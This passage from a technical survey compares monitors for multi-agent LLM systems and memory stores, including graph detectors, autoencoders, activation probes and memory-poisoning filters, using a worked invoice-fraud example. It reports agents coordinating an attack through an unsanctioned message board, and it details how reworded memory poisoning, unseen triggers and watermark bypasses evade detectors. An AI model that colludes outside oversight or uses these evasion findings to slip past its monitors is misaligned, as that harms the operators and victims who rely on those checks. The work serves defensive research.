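where x is the new value, μ is the average in the baseline and σ is the baseline's standard deviation. Suppose approvals normally take 1.2 seconds to reach the payment agent, with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds. The attacker's relay holds back the approval with the false account number, and it arrives after 2.7 seconds. Its score is (2.7 − 1.2) / 0.3 = 5, so a threshold of 3 would raise an alert.

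If delivery times followed a bell curve, only about 0.13% of legitimate approvals would score above 3. Real delivery times often include a long tail of slow messages, so the company should measure the false-positive rate on its own traffic.

The other features look normal here. Changing 4471 to 9038 does not change the approval's length, and the message still goes from the purchasing agent to the payment agent in the usual order. Without the delay, all five features would look normal. Counting is therefore more useful against dropped, delayed and replayed messages than against changed digits.

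The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* shows how operators can apply this approach. It distinguishes tracing, which reconstructs a single request, from coordination monitoring, which compares many requests with a baseline. For example, an operator could use a trace to find out why one approval was late, and coordination monitoring to notice that approvals have fallen from 40 an hour to 30.

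The guidance recommends tracking the rate of messages between agents, how often each workflow runs, how quickly agents respond, the error rate for each pair of agents, and changes in which agents communicate. Operators collect these figures during normal operation, and Amazon's monitoring service then flags statistical deviations. Operators can also compare the connections they observe between agents with the documented design. A single message from the reader agent directly to the payment agent could then raise an alert without any statistics.

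AWS warns that anomaly detection without an established baseline produces either too many false positives or missed detections. The guidance gives no thresholds or measured error rates, so each operator has to determine both for its own system.

### Scoring agents, links and paths

Separate counts can miss a problem that involves several agents. Graph methods represent each agent as a node and each message as a link between nodes, so they can score an agent in the context of its neighbours.

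*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that scores the nodes, links and whole paths in a graph of agent interactions. Before a run, the monitor builds a graph of all permitted interactions from the agents' roles and tool permissions. During the run, it adds the actual messages and tool calls. One model checks the nodes for manipulated prompts and invented tool calls, and another checks the links for injected instructions. The monitor also compares the path of the run with a library of attack paths. If a path looks suspicious but its nodes and links have passed, the monitor rechecks them more strictly. If it still finds nothing, it refers the case to a person.

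He et al. use a language model to propose likely attack paths based on the agents' permissions, and security experts revise the list. He et al. reject the simpler rule of flagging every path that nobody had predicted, because it would cause many false positives.

An attack can also follow a normal communication path. In a case study of an email assistant, two attacks took routes that harmless emails also take, so the monitor had to rely on what the agents wrote and did along the way. The altered approval in the invoice system would also follow the normal path. The study works through two example systems but reports no detection or false-positive rates, so it illustrates the method without showing how reliable it is.

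*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a detector trained on labelled attacks. In the experiments, groups of agents discussed questions over several rounds while some of them spread false information. G-Safeguard turns the messages into embeddings and passes them through a graph neural network, which updates the numbers describing each agent using its neighbours' messages. The network then estimates the probability that each agent is compromised. After each round, G-Safeguard cuts the outgoing links of the agents it flags.

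The researchers measured the share of agents that behaved wrongly or maliciously after three rounds. On average, G-Safeguard reduced this share by 22 percentage points for prompt injection on one set of exam questions, 16 points for memory poisoning and 13 points for attacks through tools. A detector trained on groups of eight agents reduced the share from 50.8% to 11.5% in a group of 65.

The tool attacks show that such a defence can make matters worse. When the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, more of them misbehaved with G-Safeguard than without it in all four arrangements of agents. In a star-shaped arrangement, for example, the share of agents that misbehaved rose from 16.7% to 25.0%. Wang and colleagues point out that G-Safeguard cannot prevent the first compromise, because it needs messages to analyse. Detecting an attack after the first compromise could be too late in the invoice system,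 where one false approval leads directly to a transfer.

Labelled attacks are hard to collect, and a detector trained on them may not recognise new kinds. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, therefore train a detector on normal conversations only. For each agent, it combines the embedding of the agent's own message with the averages for its neighbours and for the whole system. BlindGuard then adds random noise to some of the normal embeddings to create artificial anomalies, and trains a network to place normal agents close together and the artificial anomalies far away. In use, the anomaly score of agent i is

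s(i) = −(1/N) × Σⱼ cos(zᵢ, zⱼ),

where N is the number of agents and zᵢ is the list of numbers the network produces for agent i. The sum covers all the agents, including agent i itself.

Suppose four of five agents have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.2 to the fifth. The four agents each score −(1 + 3 × 0.9 + 0.2) / 5 = −0.78, and the fifth scores −(1 + 4 × 0.2) / 5 = −0.36. The fifth has the highest score, so it is the most anomalous.

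The formula measures disagreement with the group, so it depends on most of the group being honest. If three of the five agents were compromised and resembled one another, they would score −0.64 and the two honest agents would score −0.50, making the honest pair look more suspicious. Differences in role could also make honest agents look suspicious. Agents that debate the same question usually write similar messages, but a reader agent and a payment agent may not, because they do different jobs.

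G-Safeguard and BlindGuard both look for compromised agents, but on the message route the attacker changes the approval after an honest agent has sent it. A monitor that analyses the copy the payment agent received may therefore flag the purchasing agent, even though that agent wrote the correct number.

### Tracing an anomaly to its source

The agent with the highest score may also be a victim. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PropGuard*, try to trace harmful content back to where it entered the system, as follows:

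1. PropGuard creates a separate node for each agent in each round and gives it a risk score based on the agent's response.
2. Starting from the three nodes with the highest scores, a small language model follows the links between messages and rounds. It also reads the agents' memories and tool results.
3. A second language model decides which of the collected nodes are harmful. Harmful nodes with no harmful node before them count as sources.
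4. PropGuard repairs the sources, for example by cleaning a poisoned memory, and reruns the later steps that depended on them.

In one memory-poisoning case, the search started only from honest agents that the poisoned ones had influenced. It still found every poisoned agent, along with one innocent agent. Without the search, an operator might have isolated the wrong agents and left the false memories in place.

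In memory-poisoning tests across four arrangements of agents, 29.3% to 45.7% of agents were compromised without a defence, 11.3% to 18.3% with G-Safeguard, and 5.0% to 7.7% with PropGuard. These figures measure the damage that remains after an attack, not how often PropGuard would mistakenly try to repair a healthy system.

The supplier's false account number would be harder to trace, because PropGuard's graph covers a single run and the letter arrived six weeks before the payment. An investigator would need the memory entry's provenance to connect the letter to the payment.

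### Reconstructing normal runs

LumiMAS, a monitoring system by Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LumiMAS*, uses autoencoders. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a shorter list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. If it has practised only on normal runs, it tends to reconstruct unusual ones badly. The anomaly score is the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction:

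error = (1/n) × Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²,

where n is the number of features, xᵢ is the original value of a feature and x̂ᵢ is its reconstruction.

Suppose a run's duration, word count and number of tool calls, each scaled between 0 and 1, are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. The autoencoder reconstructs all three as 0.5, which gives an error of about 0.007. If the word count were unusually high, at 0.9, and the reconstruction stayed the same, the error would be about 0.057, more than eight times as high.

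LumiMAS trains one autoencoder on execution features such as duration, text length, tool failures and repeated actions, and another on embeddings of the text the agents' language models produce. The original combined detector joins the compressed outputs of the two autoencoders. A later variant, called early fusion, joins the raw features and embeddings, then trains a single autoencoder on them so that it can learn how the text and the execution normally relate.

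Solomon and colleagues simulated more than 2,000 normal runs of each application. They then tested the detectors on sets of 100 normal runs and 100 runs with a failure. The table gives their results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini.

| Failure | Detection rate, original | False-positive rate, original | Detection rate, early fusion | False-positive rate, early fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted on a website | 94.2% | 6.0% | 99.4% | 3.0% |
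| Instructions added to the user's request | 84.2% | 23.8% | 87.4% | 16.6% |
| Biased answers | 65.4% | 32.6% | 62.4% | 39.8% |
| Fabricated content | 64.6% | 11.6% | 68.2% | 32.8% |
| Memory poisoning | 60.8% | 65.4% | 81.8% | 38.0% |

The website attack sent agents from one deceptive link to the next, which used extra time and text and so clearly changed the execution features. With memory poisoning, an agent that retrieves a false fact may take no longer than usual. The original detector flagged clean runs more often than runs with poisoned memory.

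Early fusion raised the F1 score for memory poisoning from 0.536 to 0.745. Half the test runs contained a failure, so flagging every run would have scored 0.667, which is better than the original detector and only somewhat worse than early fusion. An autoencoder trained on the text alone scored 0.714, with a lower false-positive rate of 28.2%. An LLM judge scored 0.853 but took about eight seconds per run, compared with a few hundredths of a second for LumiMAS.

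Early fusion does not improve results for every failure. For example, it nearly tripled the false-positive rate for fabricated content. Results also depend on the agents' language model. When the agents ran on o3-mini, the original detector reached an F1 score of 0.750 for memory poisoning without early fusion.

The autoencoders need no examples of attacks for training, but the researchers used such examples to choose the threshold. They picked the value with the best F1 score on a set in which half the runs contained failures. Attacks should be much rarer in real use, so a threshold chosen this way would probably produce too many false alarms.

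Changes to the system can cause far more false alarms. When the researchers gave the agents of a travel-planning application a new tool for checking the weather, the false-positive rate rose from 25% to 89%. The detector still caught every attack, but only because it flagged nearly everything. Rewording one agent's description raised the rate only to 27%. Retraining the detector takes just over an hour on an ordinary processor, but the operator also needs new records of normal runs.

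### Measuring a model's internal activations

A compromised agent may write messages that look ordinary. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, look instead at activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. Their detector, AcMAS, takes the activations from the model's final layer at the end of each response. It first builds a prototype of normal behaviour from M responses in harmless runs:

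μ = (1/M) × Σₘ hₘ / |hₘ|,

where hₘ is the list of activations for response m. Dividing by its length |hₘ| gives every response equal weight. For a new response with activations h, the anomaly score is the cosine distance from the prototype:

δ = 1 − cos(h, μ).

AcMAS flags the agent if δ is above 0.12. A response with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the prototype scores 0.05 and passes, while one with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.20 and raises an alert. In the tests, lowering the threshold to 0.08 increased the false-positive rate to 12%, and raising it to 0.16 made the detector miss 15% of attacks. About 50 harmless runs were enough to build a good prototype.

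The comparison with graph methods depends on when the agents act. In a synchronous system, they work in rounds, as in an organised debate. In an asynchronous system, each agent acts when it has a task, as the invoice agents do, so graph methods that expect complete rounds have to analyse a changing mixture of new and old messages.

Xu and colleagues summarise their results as an F1 score of 0.94 for AcMAS against 0.72 for graph methods in synchronous systems, and 0.93 against 0.38 in asynchronous ones. The detailed results show that the two graph-method figures cover different methods, since 0.72 is close to the average for G-Safeguard alone, while 0.38 is the average for G-Safeguard and BlindGuard together. The table below gives each method's F1 score, averaged over five test sets, and its range of false-positive rates.

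| Detector | F1, synchronous | False-positive rate, synchronous | F1, asynchronous | False-positive rate, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 0.94 | 4–6% | 0.93 | 5–7% |
| G-Safeguard | 0.71 | 20–26% | 0.43 | 45–50% |
| BlindGuard | 0.56 | 30–35% | 0.33 | 52–56% |

AcMAS still has a large lead over the graph methods. In asynchronous systems, G-Safeguard detected 49% to 55% of attacks, hardly more than its false-positive rate, and BlindGuard flagged innocent agents more often than compromised ones. But AcMAS's developers ran the comparison, and the graph methods were not designed for asynchronous systems. G-Safeguard's results also varied widely between runs, so its averages cannot be used to predict how it would perform in any particular system.

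AcMAS checks each agent separately, so even its false alarms would add up. At a false-positive rate of 5% per check, with one check for each of the three invoice agents and independent errors, it would flag at least one agent for about 14% of invoices processed without tampering.

AcMAS also needs access to the model's internals. A company has this access if it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, but providers that offer models over the internet usually return only text. A system that uses several models needs a separate prototype for each. Detection worsened when the researchers moved AcMAS to a new kind of task, but recovered after they added harmless examples of that task to the prototype. They leave open how well AcMAS would withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

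A false account number may be a harder test than the ones Xu and colleagues used. One of their memory-poisoning tests involved general-knowledge questions, where a model may know from its training that a planted claim is wrong. The model has no such knowledge of a paper supplier's bank account. The payment agent's activations might therefore be almost the same whether it reads 9038 or 4471.

### Unusual behaviour without tampering

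Agents can change their behaviour together without anybody altering a message. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a case from the summer of 2026, in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a several-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A monitor that covered the board would have recorded an obvious anomaly, since an unapproved board would not be in the baseline of normal communication. The alert would have indicated a serious security problem, but it would have been a mistake to classify that problem as message tampering, because the agents wrote the posts themselves and any signatures on them would have been valid. A monitor that covered only approved channels could have missed the new links.

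Mistakes can also spread without an attacker. Solomon and colleagues note that multi-agent systems often amplify fabricated or biased content because one agent's error can pass to the next.

To a graph detector, such a cluster of errors could look much like false information spreading from a compromised agent. Tracing the errors back to the earliest unusual message would lead to the first agent that made the mistake, whether or not an attacker was involved.

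LumiMAS passes each run flagged as anomalous to a language model, which either identifies a cause or classifies the run as harmless. This step cut the false-positive rate by about 60% on average, but the model often labelled attacks as hallucinations (made-up content). Both manipulated and mistaken agents can produce answers that do not fit their input.

Other records can narrow down the cause. If the late approval in the invoice system raises an alert, an investigator can compare the sent and received copies. They will differ if somebody changed the account number in transit. If both copies contain 9038, the purchasing agent may have read a false document or made a mistake. If both contain 4471, the delay may have been an ordinary network fault.

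An attack through memory may produce no unusual message, because the payment agent finds the false account number there without asking another agent.

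## Scoring memory entries before they are stored

A detector that scores each new entry before the memory system saves it could stop a memory attack at the start, but it has little evidence to use. When the reader agent saves the details from the letter, nobody has made a payment yet, and the write carries a valid signature. The detector can use only the entry's text, its source, and what the company already knows about its agents and their memories.

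### Measuring closeness to recent queries

MEMSAD, a detector published in May 2026, relies on how agents search their memory. A poisoned entry has no effect unless a search returns it, so an entry meant to redirect payments to the paper supplier has to be close to the payment agent's future questions about that supplier. Nobody knows the exact questions in advance, but recent ones are a reasonable guide, and software can measure how close a new entry is to them.

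For a new entry c and a list of recent queries q₁ to qₘ, the score is

score(c) = 0.5 × maxⱼ cos(c, qⱼ) + 0.5 × meanⱼ cos(c, qⱼ).

The maximum is high for an entry that closely matches one particular question, and the mean is high for an entry that is fairly close to many. MEMSAD also scores a set of harmless entries, 50 in the main tests, against the same queries. It flags the new entry if

score(c) > μ + 2σ,

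where μ is the average score of the harmless entries and σ is their standard deviation.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that harmless entries have an average score of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The threshold is then 0.40 + 2 × 0.08 = 0.56. The entry with account 9038 has a similarity of 0.78 to last month's query about the paper supplier's account and an average similarity of 0.42 to all recent queries. Its score is (0.78 + 0.42) / 2 = 0.60, which is above the threshold, so MEMSAD flags it.

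An entry with the supplier's correct account would be about as close to the same query. If its maximum were 0.76 and its mean 0.42, it would score 0.59, and MEMSAD would flag it too. The score estimates how likely the agent is to retrieve an entry, and the agent also retrieves the most useful memories most often. An alert is therefore a reason to check where an entry came from, but only weak evidence that it is false.

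The method's main advantage is a mathematical guarantee that if a small, continuous change moves an entry's embedding away from the query the attacker is targeting, the entry's detection score and retrieval rank both fall. This is because the detector and the memory search both depend on the cosine similarity between the entry and that query. An attacker who moves an entry far enough to pass the detector therefore also makes the agent less likely to retrieve it.

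The proof assumes that the targeted query, or one like it, is already among the recent queries. For the combined score, it also assumes that the mean similarity does not work strongly against the maximum. More importantly, attackers change words, which moves the embedding in jumps that the guarantee does not cover.

### How much MEMSAD detected

The main tests added 5 to 15 poisoned entries to a memory of 1,000 harmless synthetic ones, such as reminders, calendar events and user preferences. They covered three published attacks. AgentPoison plants passages that a search returns when a query contains a chosen trigger phrase. In MINJA, an ordinary user gets the agent itself to save the false content. InjecMEM plants entries that match a broad range of queries.

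| Attack | Poisoned entries | Queries that retrieved one | AUROC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 5 | 100%, with the trigger | 0.870 | 0% |
| MINJA | 10 | 14% | 0.914 | 40% |
| InjecMEM | 15 | 7% | 0.816 | 20% |

The average AUROC was 0.867, so poisoned entries usually scored higher than harmless ones. Most poisoned entries still scored below the threshold, including all five AgentPoison passages. Those passages had a similarity of only about 0.45 to ordinary queries, and the threshold was 0.482. Their similarity to queries containing the trigger phrase was about 0.78, but the list of recent queries included none.

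Adding queries with the trigger to the list raised the detection rate for AgentPoison from 0% to 100% and the AUROC to 1.00. An operator can use this trigger-aware calibration only if they already know the trigger or have it in the query log, which might happen only after the attacker has started using it. The 0% rate is therefore the better estimate of how often this method would detect an attack with a previously unseen trigger.

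The MINJA and InjecMEM entries that MEMSAD missed were less dangerous because searches seldom returned them, but the risk grows with the number of queries. If each query independently has a 14% chance of retrieving a poisoned entry, the probability that at least one of 20 queries does so is 1 − 0.86²⁰, or about 95%.

Detection rates also varied widely with the set-up. Across six embedding models, the detection rate for InjecMEM ranged from 0% to 100%. For MINJA, it was 80% to 100% in tests with five poisoned entries, compared with 40% in the main test with ten. In a smaller memory of 200 entries, lowering the threshold from two standard deviations above the mean to one raised the detection rate for InjecMEM from 40% to 80%, but also raised the false-positive rate from 0% to 10%.

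The choice of recent queries matters even more for false alarms. MEMSAD flagged no harmless entries in the main test. A separate test of calibration queries, also with a memory of 1,000 entries, gave these results for MINJA:

| Queries used to set the threshold | AUROC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject area | 0.914 | 13.8% |
| Half from the same subject area | 0.914 | 37.0% |
| Random | 0.914 | 95.4% |

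The threshold became useless even though the ranking of entries stayed the same. Harmless entries probably score low against unrelated queries, so a threshold set with such queries would be too low for real ones. Even the best case, 13.8%, is hard to reconcile with the zero in the main test. A company whose agents take on a new kind of work should expect the false-positive rate to change, and would need to recalibrate the threshold with its own queries.

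The results for reworded attacks are also inconsistent. In one test, an attacker who knew MEMSAD's settings evaded it with 80% to 100% of entries, depending on the attack, without making them harder to retrieve. In another, MEMSAD detected 100% of reworded AgentPoison passages (with trigger-aware calibration) and 80% of reworded MINJA entries, but no reworded InjecMEM entries. An extended version that also compares patterns of characters detected 40% of the reworded InjecMEM entries.

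A detector that catches only some poisoned entries may do little to stop the poison from spreading. In a simulation of 20 agents that shared a memory, MEMSAD reduced the number of new poisoned entries from 23 to 18, but every agent still encountered the poison, as quickly as without a defence. A threshold of one standard deviation stopped the spread but caused the false alarms described above.

### The composite's perfect result

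The same study reports that a combination of detectors caught every poisoned entry and flagged no harmless ones. One detector checks for a hidden statistical watermark in the wording of legitimate entries. Another, called the proactive check, measures an entry's average similarity to 16 preset questions about sensitive subjects.

| Detector | AgentPoison | MINJA | InjecMEM | False-positive rate |
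|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark check | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Proactive check | 100% | 7% | 60% | 1% |
| MEMSAD | 0% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Composite | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The main description of the composite does not fit this result. In that description, the watermark check has a weight of 0.50, the proactive check 0.30 and a set of text rules 0.20, and the composite flags an entry if the weighted sum of their votes exceeds 0.50. If each vote is 0 or 1, a vote from the watermark check alone adds exactly 0.50, which is not enough to flag the entry. For MINJA, the proactive check would seldom add the further vote needed, and the text rules flagged only 40% of entries.

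According to the study's appendix, the tested composite did not use the weights. It flagged an entry if the watermark check, the proactive check or MEMSAD flagged it. The watermark check alone had a 100% detection rate, so the composite's rate had to be 100% too, and the other two detectors added nothing to it.

The rule also means the composite flags every harmless entry that any component flags. The proactive check flags 1% of harmless entries, so the composite's false-positive rate cannot be 0%. The appendix gives an upper limit of 4%.

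A larger problem is that the watermark check works only if poisoned entries lack the watermark. In MINJA, the agent saves the false content through its normal route, and according to the appendix, such entries bypass the check. The appendix attributes the perfect result on MINJA to MEMSAD, but MEMSAD detected only 40% in the main test. If the watermark check fails, the other two detectors together catch 40% to 47% of MINJA entries and 60% to 80% of InjecMEM entries. The lower limits apply if one detector catches nothing that the other misses, and the upper limits apply if they never catch the same entry.

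The supplier's letter would bypass the watermark check in the same way, because the reader agent writes the entry itself. The composite would have only the proactive check and MEMSAD to detect that attack.

### Looking for forged records

*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes SENTINEL, a filter for a narrower kind of memory poisoning, in which an attacker forges records of the agent's own reasoning. An example is a note that somebody has already confirmed the supplier's new account. Four simple layers check keywords, sources and known patterns. A fifth layer, the Reasoning Guard, gives five scores between 0 and 1 to each entry that resembles a record of reasoning.

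| Signal | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Source | An entry from an outside or unknown source that reads like the agent's own decision log |
| Self-reference | A claim about earlier runs that does not match the number of records in memory |
| Phrase density | Many phrases that are common in forged records |
| Implausible claims | Perfect results over a large number of runs |
| Structure | An opening that is typical of forged records |

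The total score is the average of the five,

F = 0.2 × (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅),

and SENTINEL rejects the entry if F exceeds 0.5. Three signals at full strength give 0.6, enough for a rejection, while two give only 0.4. A genuine record can therefore share one or two features with forgeries and still reach memory. The calculation uses simple text matching and takes less than a millisecond.

Without SENTINEL, the forged entries made an agent that imports medical records skip its safety checks in all 50 trials on each of three models. With SENTINEL, the agent never skipped them. SENTINEL also reduced the attack's success rate from 52% to 6% for a question-answering agent and from 48% to 0% for a shopping agent. In the medical tests, removing SENTINEL's Reasoning Guard layer returned the attack's success rate to 100%, while removing any other layer made no difference.

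SENTINEL rejected none of 326 harmless records, 26 written by hand and 300 collected from agents at work. But Karamchandani and colleagues derived the list of suspicious phrases from the templates that generated their own attack, so the test mostly measured how well SENTINEL detects the forgeries it was designed for. When they reworded the attack, the Reasoning Guard gave no significant protection.

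Rahman and Kim, who proposed the execution log described earlier, built their own copy of the Reasoning Guard and found the same weakness. When the notes were reworded, GPT-4o skipped the safety step in all 300 trials with SENTINEL, so the filter was no better than no defence.

Their results for harmless activity were much worse than the original results. SENTINEL blocked 33% of legitimate operations in the main tests, and 50% with an agent built on LangChain, a widely used software framework. The agents in the main tests recorded their work in three styles, one resembling an audit log. SENTINEL rejected the genuine audit-style records because they used much the same words as forgeries.

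The two false-positive rates have different units, since Karamchandani and colleagues counted rejected records and Rahman and Kim counted lost operations. Their samples differ even more. A company whose agents write "validation complete" after every check could see many false alarms, while one whose agents keep informal notes might see almost none. Finding zero false positives in 326 records is weak evidence about the rate for writing styles missing from those records.

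Comparing an entry with the agent's ordinary notes did not solve the problem either. Rahman and Kim tested a detector that scores how familiar an entry's words are, using notes about other subjects as the baseline. Genuine notes scored between 0.111 and 0.286, and reworded forgeries between 0.100 and 0.294. With a threshold chosen to keep the genuine notes, the detector flagged six of 24 forged variants. Rahman and Kim place this detector in the same family as MEMSAD, but it compares an entry's words with past notes, while MEMSAD compares embeddings with recent queries. The detector's failure therefore does not show how MEMSAD would perform on forged records.

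### Asking a language model

An LLM judge can assess an entry's meaning without a list of phrases or a set of recent queries. For comparison, the MEMSAD study tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge, with instructions to label each entry legitimate or malicious. It labeled every entry correctly, with 20 poisoned and 50 harmless entries for each attack. It took about 1.2 seconds per entry, over 1,000 times as long as MEMSAD.

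The poisoned entries in that test contained obvious commands, such as an instruction to override safety checks, so the perfect result is weak evidence of how scoring would perform on harder cases. For example, an entry stating that the paper supplier's account ends in 9038 contains no command. Dash and colleagues argue that the harm in such an entry is apparent only when it is compared with what the agent is allowed to store and do.

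*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested an LLM judge on five long conversations that contained no attacks. The judge read each turn before the memory system extracted anything from it. The conversations had 750 turns in total, and the judge blocked the same three (0.4%) in each of three runs. It increased the system's token use by 1.5%. A cheaper filter with eight text patterns blocked nothing.

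The judge did not measurably reduce the accuracy of the agent's answers. Accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points, but Bhowmik does not count this as a benefit. Blocking one turn changes the memories that the system extracts from later turns, and ordinary variation between runs can be just as large. In one conversation, accuracy changed by 9 points with a defence that blocked nothing.

A false-positive rate of 0.4% per turn is low, but the study did not measure detection. The judge used a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and was tested on personal conversations. It might flag business letters about payments more often.

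### When the harm appears later

*MemPoison* (2026) compares several write-time checks on the same attacks. The benchmark contains 1,227 cases of three kinds. Some entries are harmful on their own, some become harmful only when the agent retrieves several of them together, and some have little effect until a particular situation arises. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent produced the attacker's intended response, so lower numbers are better.

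| Defence | Harmful alone | Harmful together | Harmful later | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% |
| Filter for novel entries | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% | 43.4% |
| Memory sanitisation | 8.4% | 29.8% | 37.0% | 27.3% |
| Consistency check | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% |
| LLM judge | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% |
| Mixed defence | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% |

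The LLM judge was the best single method overall, but the consistency check did better on entries that were harmful on their own. The filter for novel entries did little against those entries, perhaps because a false fact doesn't have to look unusual.

A detector that scores entries one at a time can miss a danger that comes from combining them. Suppose one entry records that the paper supplier has changed banks, and another that staff should always use the most recent account details on file. Each could be true and useful, and a detector that rejected every entry of this kind would also reject much of what the agent needs to remember. The danger becomes visible only when the payment agent retrieves both along with the false account number, and the detector may not have all three when it scores an entry for storage.

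*MemPoison* found that, on average, 25.8% of entries that were harmful on their own passed the write-time checks and went on to cause the response the attacker wanted, compared with 47.2% of entries that became harmful later.

When there was no poison, the defences in the table lowered the agents' accuracy only slightly, from 94.4% to between 93% and 94%. The checks may still have blocked many harmless entries, because an agent can often answer correctly without the missing entry.

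### Trust scores

A system can also combine several checks into one score and keep it with the entry. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested this with an agent that answers questions about medical records by writing database code. Each entry consists of a question, the knowledge the agent used and its code. The trust score, between 0 and 1, is calculated as follows:

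1. A language model, the same one that runs the agent, assesses whether the code is safe and relevant to the question.
2. The software adjusts the score by comparing the agent's answer with the correct one from the dataset and searching for known patterns of poisoning. It can also rerun the code in isolation.
3. The system saves the entry only if the score is high enough and no critical check has failed.
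4. At retrieval, the system lowers the scores of older entries and ignores any that fall below a threshold.

Sunil and colleagues ran the defence on 101 poisoned queries, each of which tried to redirect requests about one patient to another patient's record. With GPT-4o-mini, 23 candidate entries reached the memory filter, which rejected them all, so nothing was stored. Their scores averaged 0.28, and none exceeded 0.4. Only two of the 23 came from the poisoned queries, so the filter also rejected harmless entries.

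With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the filter considered 151 entries. It accepted 82, all with a score of exactly 1.0, and rejected 69, all with scores of 0.4 or less. The filter was a poor detector despite this wide gap in scores. Of the 82 accepted entries, 54 were poisoned and 28 were harmless, so about two-thirds of the new memory came from the attacker. The filter let through more than half of the 101 poisoned queries.

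Adjusting the threshold would not have helped, because any value between 0.4 and 1.0 admits the same 82 entries. A threshold of 0.5 at retrieval removes none of them. Lowering scores with age does not separate poisoned entries from harmless ones either, because entries of the same age lose the same amount. The gap in scores reflected the model's confidence in the entries, which was as high for false entries as for true ones.

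The test also gave the defence an advantage it would lack in ordinary use, because the dataset supplied the correct answers to the agent's questions.

### Checking the source and the permission to write

An independent record can partly replace an answer key. *MemSentry* (2026) describes a related detector, MIVL, that checks an entry's source and looks for commands, changes of meaning, unusual timing and contradictions with other memories. If the company's memory already contains account 4471, a new entry giving account 9038 contradicts it, however plain the wording. A genuine change of bank would cause the same contradiction, so somebody needs to check the entry before concluding that it was tampered with.

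*MemSentry* checks where a proposed entry came from, whether the writer has permission to make it, how risky its content is and what damage it could do later. It then accepts the entry, sends it for review or quarantines it. Review and quarantine matter when a score cannot establish whether an entry is true. The company could keep the new account number out of the agents' memory until an employee has called the supplier on a phone number the company already had.

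Strict limits on what each agent may store could sometimes make the score unnecessary. Dash and colleagues recommend precise limits of this kind as the simplest first defence. The reader agent could be allowed to save delivery dates and contact names but not bank details, which would come only from the approved supplier register. The letter's account number would then never enter memory, whatever its score. A genuine change of bank would also have to go through the register, so the supplier might wait longer for its first payment to the new account.

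## Checking retrieved memories and auditing the memory store

Unlike a write-time check, a check at retrieval can use the question the agent is working on and the other entries that the same search returned. It could therefore detect when the two harmless-looking notes about bank details, described earlier, appear next to account 9038 just before a payment.

Screening memory entries before storage and screening them after retrieval complement each other. *HEAMS* (2026) tested a memory system on 360 attacks from MPBench. Without screening, 60.0% of the agent's answers followed the poisoned memory. With a language model screening entries at both points, 11.4% did.

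Screening retrieved entries one at a time leaves most of the extra evidence unused. In the attack-free conversations described earlier, Bhowmik also tested a judge that read each retrieved memory without the question or the conversation turn it came from. The judge dropped 2.2% of the memories, compared with 0.4% of turns for the write-time judge on the same model. The agent retrieved ten memories per question, so 14.9% of questions lost at least one. A blind audit of 50 dropped memories found that only two were dropped with good reason. Of the other 48, 26 were relevant to the question, but losing them turned a correct answer into a wrong one in only three cases. Accuracy therefore did not fall measurably, even though the judge often withheld useful evidence.

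### Three signs of coordinated writing

An attacker who plants several entries leaves a pattern that no single entry contains. Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, look for this pattern in the entries' metadata before anything reads their text. For a batch of k retrieved entries, their detector calculates three features:

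- time = pairs of entries written close together / all pairs
- writers = 1 − (number of different writers / k)
- context = largest number of entries with the same context tag / k

A context tag records where an entry came from, such as a particular session.

In their example, a user asks whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich, which contains beef, and the attacker wants the agent to say yes. The search returns four entries. One writer planted three of them at two-second intervals in a single session, and the fourth is a legitimate definition from another writer. The four entries form six pairs, three of which are close in time, so the time feature is 3/6 = 0.50. The four entries come from two writers, so the writer feature is 1 − 2/4 = 0.50. Three of the four entries share a tag, so the context feature is 3/4 = 0.75.

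MemShield rescales the features, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds a constant and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1 with a logistic function:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−sum)).

The example scores 0.91, above the threshold of 0.78, so MemShield flags the batch without calling a language model. The threshold is the 95th percentile of scores for clean batches, so about 5% of clean batches exceed it by design.

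An LLM judge reads each entry in the remaining batches. MemShield flags a batch if the judge assigns any entry a probability of being malicious above a second threshold. This threshold comes with a statistical limit on false alarms.

Deshmukh and colleagues tested 48 combinations of four language models, three embedding models and four datasets. Each combination had 30 clean batches and 60 poisoned ones.

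| Judge's model | Detection rate, judge alone | Detection rate, MemShield | False-positive rate, MemShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 31% | 99% | 12.2% |
| Llama 8B | 64% | 99% | 10.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 56% | 99% | 9.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 99% | 6.4% |
| Mean | 38% | 99% | 9.6% |

The Mistral judge gave so many entries a probability near 1 that its threshold rose to 1, and it flagged nothing. The larger Llama model rarely flagged individual entries. The three metadata features alone also had a detection rate of 99%, so the judge added almost nothing against these attacks. The false-positive rate exceeded 10% in 23 of the 48 combinations, but each rate is based on 30 clean batches, so one false alarm changes it by 3.3 percentage points.

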